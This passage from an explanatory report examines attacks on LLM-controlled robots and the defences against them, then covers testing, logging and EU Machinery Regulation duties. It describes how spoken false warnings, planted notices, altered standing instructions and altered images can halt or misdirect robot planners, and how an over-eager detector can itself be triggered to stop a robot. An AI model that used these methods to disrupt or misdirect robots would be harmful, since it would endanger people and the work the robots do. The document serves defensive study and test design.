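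A model could check a claim about a spill or a child against the camera image, but not a claim about the inside of the motor. The attack's highest success rate was 98.3%, in conversations with several turns. Two different warnings were at least twice as effective as the same warning given twice. The models seemed to treat the different warnings as independent evidence, although both came from the attacker.

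Steinberg and Gal tried seven versions of the model's standing instructions, including a baseline that trusted all audio. Every version that reduced successful attacks also made the model respond less to real hazards, and under the strictest version it did not respond to them at all.

Instead of stopping the robot completely, some versions caused other disruptions, such as repeatedly acknowledging the warning or alerting people for no reason. With these included, the disruption rate reached 99% in the worst case. This rate needs to be compared with normal operation, because one model, Qwen3-VL, chose such an action in 9.8% to 59.8% of trials without any attack, depending on its instructions.

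The study used still images and no robot moved, so it doesn't show how long an attacker could keep a real one idle. It provides some evidence for keeping the operator's orders on a separate channel from background speech. When the operator gave orders by text and only background speech came through the audio transcript, attacks succeeded 2.2% to 3.9% of the time, depending on the model. When the operator's orders also came as audio, attacks succeeded 4.9% to 14.0% of the time.

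Marking the attacker's voice as unknown was less reliable. Compared with unlabelled audio, it reduced the attack's success rate from 11.8% to 4.9% on InternVL3.5 but raised it from 12.2% to 14.0% on Qwen3-VL. The software around the model therefore has to enforce the difference between known and unknown speakers, because the model may not.

Slightly altered images can have a similar effect. Steinberg and Gal cite FreezeVLA, an attack that used such images to make vision-language-action models stop producing movements, and succeeded in 76.2% of attempts.

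If a detector stops the robot at every alarm, attackers can stop the robot by triggering an alarm. For example, someone could put up a notice that looks like a prompt injection, and the detector would stop the robot even if the planner would have ignored the notice. It is better to keep the notice's text away from the planner and continue the signed mission.

Spoken warnings need more caution, because ignoring a real one could injure someone. The robot could pause for ten seconds whenever anyone tells it to stop, while a distance sensor checks for people and obstacles. If the path is clear, the robot could continue slowly. After three such pauses in a few minutes, it could move to a safe waiting place and call staff. The attacker would still interrupt the robot's work, but someone would soon come to investigate. The emergency stop button should work immediately, regardless of the detector's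 output.

### Designing a test

A good test pairs each attack with a legitimate case that differs only in the evidence the detector should use to tell them apart.

| Legitimate case | Attack | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Closure notice, then a newly signed mission to Station 103 | The same notice without a new mission | The signature |
| Shouted warning with a person in the robot's path | The same words from a loudspeaker, with a clear path | The distance sensor |
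| Technician logs in and edits the model's instructions | The same edit from an unknown device | The login record |
| Robot takes a knife to the chopping board, as ordered | The same order, but the plan ends at someone's hand | The order and the position of the hand |

The detector passes a pair only if it catches the attack and accepts the legitimate case. A detector that blocks everything would catch all the attacks but pass none of the pairs. One that catches 95% of attacks and accepts 90% of legitimate cases would pass about 86% of pairs if the errors were independent.

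Chepuri and Srivastava recommend reporting physical safety, authorisation and useful work separately. Otherwise a robot might seem secure because it does nothing, or useful because it completes the wrong mission.

Testing against a fixed set of attacks overstates protection, because real attackers change their methods when a defence blocks them. Developers should therefore keep whole types of attack out of development and save them for the final test. For example, if they adjust a detector using attacks that rely on written signs, the final test could include false sensor readings and changed configuration files. Testers should also be able to see the detector's decisions and try again, and they should report the number of attempts.

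The size of the test needed depends on the claim it has to support. If a detector catches 95 of 100 independent attacks, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. A hundred repeats of one attack would give much less evidence about how well the detector catches other attacks.

Showing that a detector has a very low false-alarm rate takes far more data. If it raises no false alarms on n independent legitimate commands, a team can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Demonstrating a rate below one in 105,000 therefore takes about 315,000 legitimate commands with no false alarms. At 2,000 commands a day, collecting them would take more than five months. The team could run the detector on a working robot without letting it block anything, but they would also have to confirm that the commands were legitimate.

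The results should include the delays for the slowest 1% of checks as well as the average, because those checks would affect 20 commands a day. They should also include what the robot did while it waited. Testers should overload the network and disconnect the cloud model too, because an attacker may do the same.

Testers should score recovery separately. After each alarm, they can measure how long the robot takes to return to useful work, and check whether it drops or damages anything and whether planted text remains in its memory. They should then repeat the attack. If it works the second time, the detector has stopped one command without removing the cause.

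### What existing benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks cover parts of this plan, as Chepuri and Srivastava explain:

- SafeAgentBench tests whether language-model agents can plan safely in simulated surroundings. It combines ordinary tasks with explicit hazards, so it can measure both safety and useful work.
- RoboJailBench pairs harmless goals with hostile ones and reports security together with task performance.
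- EmbodiedGovBench covers limits on the robot's capabilities, human override, recovery and the completeness of audit records.

None of them mainly tests whether the operator authorised a safe action. Chepuri and Srivastava designed a paired benchmark to fill this gap but have not yet run it at full scale.

There may be no public dataset that combines prompts, plans, ROS 2 traffic and robot motion. ROSPaCe records network, operating-system and ROS 2 activity but no prompts. HarmPlan contains plans but no network traffic or recorded robot motion. Combining the two wouldn't help because they come from different systems, so a detector could learn to recognise the system instead of the attack.

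A development team would probably have to record its own data. Every record needs a timestamp from a shared clock and an identifier linking the mission, prompt, resulting plan, ROS 2 goal and the robot's measured path. The dataset should include failed grasps, blocked corridors and genuine changes of mission, because these are the most likely causes of false alarms.

### What to log

Operators need similar records to investigate an alarm. The log should keep the evidence that an LLM-aware detector uses, such as the mission, the planner's inputs and their sources, and the robot's independently measured position. It should also include:

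- the exact prompt, and the model's name and version
- every command, the verdict of each check and the reason for any rejection
- ROS 2 goals, cancellations and results
- changes to software, standing instructions and settings, with the account and device responsible
- each alarm, the response, and who allowed the robot to restart

The log has to include accepted commands as well as rejected ones. Without the accepted commands, nobody can calculate the false-alarm rate or look for attacks that the detector missed. Someone should also record whether an attack, a fault or a legitimate request caused each alarm.

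A hospital robot's log may contain patients' names, voices and faces, so the log is worth stealing. The hospital could keep full images for a short period and then only the text, checksums and decisions, unless an alarm makes the images relevant. The log should be on a separate machine, where the planner can add entries but can't change or delete them.

### Evidence of interference under EU law

The Machinery Regulation will make part of this logging compulsory for the machines it covers. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the start date as 20 January 2027.

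Section 1.1.9 of the Regulation's Annex III covers "protection against corruption". The machine must collect evidence of any intervention, legitimate or illegitimate, in its software or in hardware that gives access to software critical for meeting the safety requirements. It must also collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. The manufacturer must identify and protect safety-critical software and data. The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely.

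Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation", where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. It also sets two periods for keeping records:

| Record | How long |
|---|---|
| Data about interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale or first use | Five years after the upload |
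| Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" | One year after collection |

Both records exist only to show a national authority, when it makes a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. An operator who wants to investigate attacks should therefore plan a separate security log.

It isn't clear whether a robot with an unchanging language model counts as "self-evolving", because the model can produce new behaviour without learning anything after installation. A guide to the Regulation is in preparation and will cover AI, but it won't be legally binding, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

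The duty to collect evidence seems to fit some attacks on LLM-controlled robots much better than others. Replacing the model's standing instructions changes the robot's configuration, so the robot should keep evidence of it. A misleading notice on a wall changes neither the software nor the configuration, so section 1.1.9 probably doesn't require the robot to record it. The rule on malicious attempts could cover the notice if the notice led to a hazard, but the trip to Station 103 is physically safe. A manufacturer could probably comply with both rules and still have no record of why the package went to the wrong station.

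The Regulation also has exceptions, including cars, aircraft, military machines and some household appliances. A manufacturer of home robots would need to check which rules apply to its product.

Manufacturers have asked for more time. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argued in January that the requirements lacked clarity and that technical standards would arrive too late. It asked the Commission to align the requirements with the timetable of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. In April, the Commission told its expert group that it foresaw no delay. The standard for these requirements, EN 50742, was due in October 2026.

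An amendment to the EU's AI rules in July 2026 made the Machinery Regulation the main law for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. EUROGIP explains that the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Regulation by 2 August 2028. The existing safety requirements apply in the meantime.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and actively exploited vulnerabilities. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours, according to Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026). A robot manufacturer can meet these deadlines more easily if its logs already link the model's inputs to the robot's movements.
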